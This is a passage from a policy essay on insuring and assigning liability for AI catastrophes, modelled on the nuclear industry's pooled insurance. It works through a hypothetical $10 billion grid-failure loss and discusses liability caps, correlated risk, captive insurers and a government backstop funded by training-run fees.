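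Trout wants exclusive liability mainly because it makes the risk easier to insure. If victims could sue the developer, the cloud provider and the hospital, each would need cover for the same accident, and insurers can provide only a limited amount. Under exclusive liability, the hospital would lose its legal reason to guard against a catastrophe, but Trout argues that developers can usually prevent such harm more cheaply, especially as models become more autonomous.

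He also expects insurers to act partly as regulators. Nuclear insurers inspect plants and recommend changes. Plant owners jointly own a nonprofit mutual insurer, which requires its members to join an industry body that conducts its own inspections. That body once got a utility's chief executive fired by sending the utility's board warnings that managers had ignored. Two other proposals borrow from the nuclear system. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes combining mandatory insurance, an industry pool and federal reinsurance. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a federal backstop that would develop in stages.

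### A $10 billion loss

Suppose Larkspur's agent disables part of a power grid and causes $10 billion in losses. Six developers hold permits, and Congress has copied the nuclear amounts, treating each developer like one reactor.

| Layer | Nuclear accident, 95 reactors | AI accident, six developers | AI accident, larger contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
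| Shared layer | $9.5 billion | $948 million | $9.5 billion |
| Surcharge | None needed | $47 million | None needed |
| Left for victims or Congress | $0 | $8.5 billion | $0 |

The nuclear industry could pay the whole amount. Each reactor's share would be $100 million, well below the maximum. But the law limits what owners pay to about $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the money would take more than four years, and victims might have to wait.

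With six developers, victims would receive about 15% of their losses under the same rules. To cover the full loss, each developer would have to contribute about $1.6 billion. Larkspur spends more than the roughly $3 billion it earns each year, so it might go bankrupt. If it did, the other five would owe $1.9 billion each.

Even if Larkspur survived, it would bear only about a sixth of the shared cost of its own mistake, and its rivals would pay the rest. That would give them a strong reason to watch Larkspur closely, as nuclear operators watch each other. The law could improve on the nuclear rule by making the responsible developer pay first, up to a large share of its assets, before collecting from the others. It could also base contributions on revenue, so that a small developer would not owe as much as Google.

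### A risk with no history

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, and they have none from an AI catastrophe because there has never been one. Trout (2026) replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that every new risk lacks a history and that AI is easier to test than a reactor. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated one serious accident every 400 reactor-years, which proved roughly right, while a government study estimated one every 20,000.

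That is good evidence that insurers can price a rare disaster with little data, but it is weaker evidence for AI, which changes much faster than reactors do. A reactor built in 1975 was much the same machine ten years later. Trout and colleagues say that the length of tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, so past losses soon become a poor guide to future ones. They want insurers to rely on frequent tests instead, but tests are least reliable for deliberate misuse and rare failures, which cause the losses that matter most here.

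Correlated losses are a bigger obstacle. Insurance works because most policyholders don't have accidents at the same time. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so one flaw could produce thousands of claims in a day. *The coverage gap*, from aicentral, reports that an Aon executive told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from a single company, but not that kind of simultaneous failure.

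A pool of developers has the same weakness. If a disaster made customers and investors abandon AI, the six companies might all struggle to pay at the same time. Nuclear plant owners, by contrast, could mostly keep selling electricity after an accident at another plant.

Trout argues that the main benefit of catastrophe insurance is that it gives insurers a reason to monitor developers. This requires an independent insurer, but he expects the largest AI companies to set up captives, subsidiaries that insure their own parents and would be no real check on them. He favors a mutual insurer owned by the whole industry. If developers don't form one, the government could require cover and make insurers offer it jointly. A permit law should require an outside insurer to carry at least part of the risk, because a developer allowed to use its own assets as proof that it can pay damages would also lack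 an independent monitor.

### Is a liability limit a subsidy?

A limit on liability moves any loss above it from the company to victims or taxpayers. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, a January 2026 paper on liability for AI, discusses the objection that state-backed compensation lets companies keep their profits while the public takes on their losses. With the nuclear amounts in the example, the public would bear $8.5 billion of the $10 billion loss.

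Trout answers that bankruptcy already limits liability. If Larkspur could pay only $2 billion, a $20 billion limit backed by insurance would leave victims better off than unlimited liability that Larkspur couldn't pay. He adds that a limit far above $200 billion would probably not make developers more careful and would lead them to do less instead.

The argument is sound for Larkspur but much weaker for Google, whose parent company is worth trillions of dollars. A $16 billion limit would protect Google from losses it could easily pay. Trout says the limit should be well above what the liable company could pay, which for Google would mean almost no limit. The simplest solution is to require insurance without limiting liability, as California does for driverless cars. Insurers don't need a limit on the developer's liability, because each policy already limits what they pay.

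### The state as insurer of last resort

Some disasters would be too large for any insurer or pool to cover. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government promise in advance to pay for these and charge developers a fee for each large training run. Governments usually help after a disaster anyway, so a fee would at least make developers pay something toward the risk. Trout criticizes the fees the government used to charge under the nuclear program because they depended only on a plant's power output, which gave owners no reason to run it more safely.

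Officials would set the fee by surveying experts, including developers. To discourage careless or dishonest answers, they would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which asks respondents for their own answer and for the share of others they expect to give each answer. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. If 30 percent of experts put the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in 100, but respondents had expected only 20 percent to say so, the 30 percent would earn a bonus. Developers would still want a low fee, so most respondents would have to be independent.

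The fees would help pay for safety research through a matching formula that favors projects with many supporters. The formula adds the square roots of the contributions and squares the total. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, it would receive $16 million, of which $12 million would be public money. If one developer gave the full $4 million, the government would add nothing.

Weil and Arnold think a tax on AI risk is impractical because nobody can measure the risk in advance. Liability doesn't require that estimate, but after the worst disasters there might be no company left to pay and no court to sue in. Trout accepts that the government couldn't pay for such a disaster either. In that case the fee would work only as a tax that discourages risky training.

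The fee's design needs more work. Trout's sample survey question is about how likely a disaster is from a model trained with a given amount of computing power. The answer would be the same for a careful developer and a careless one, which is close to the flaw he finds in the nuclear fees. Officials would also have to ask how much particular safeguards reduce the risk, then check which developers have them. A permit authority could check this because it would already have each developer's test results and security plans.
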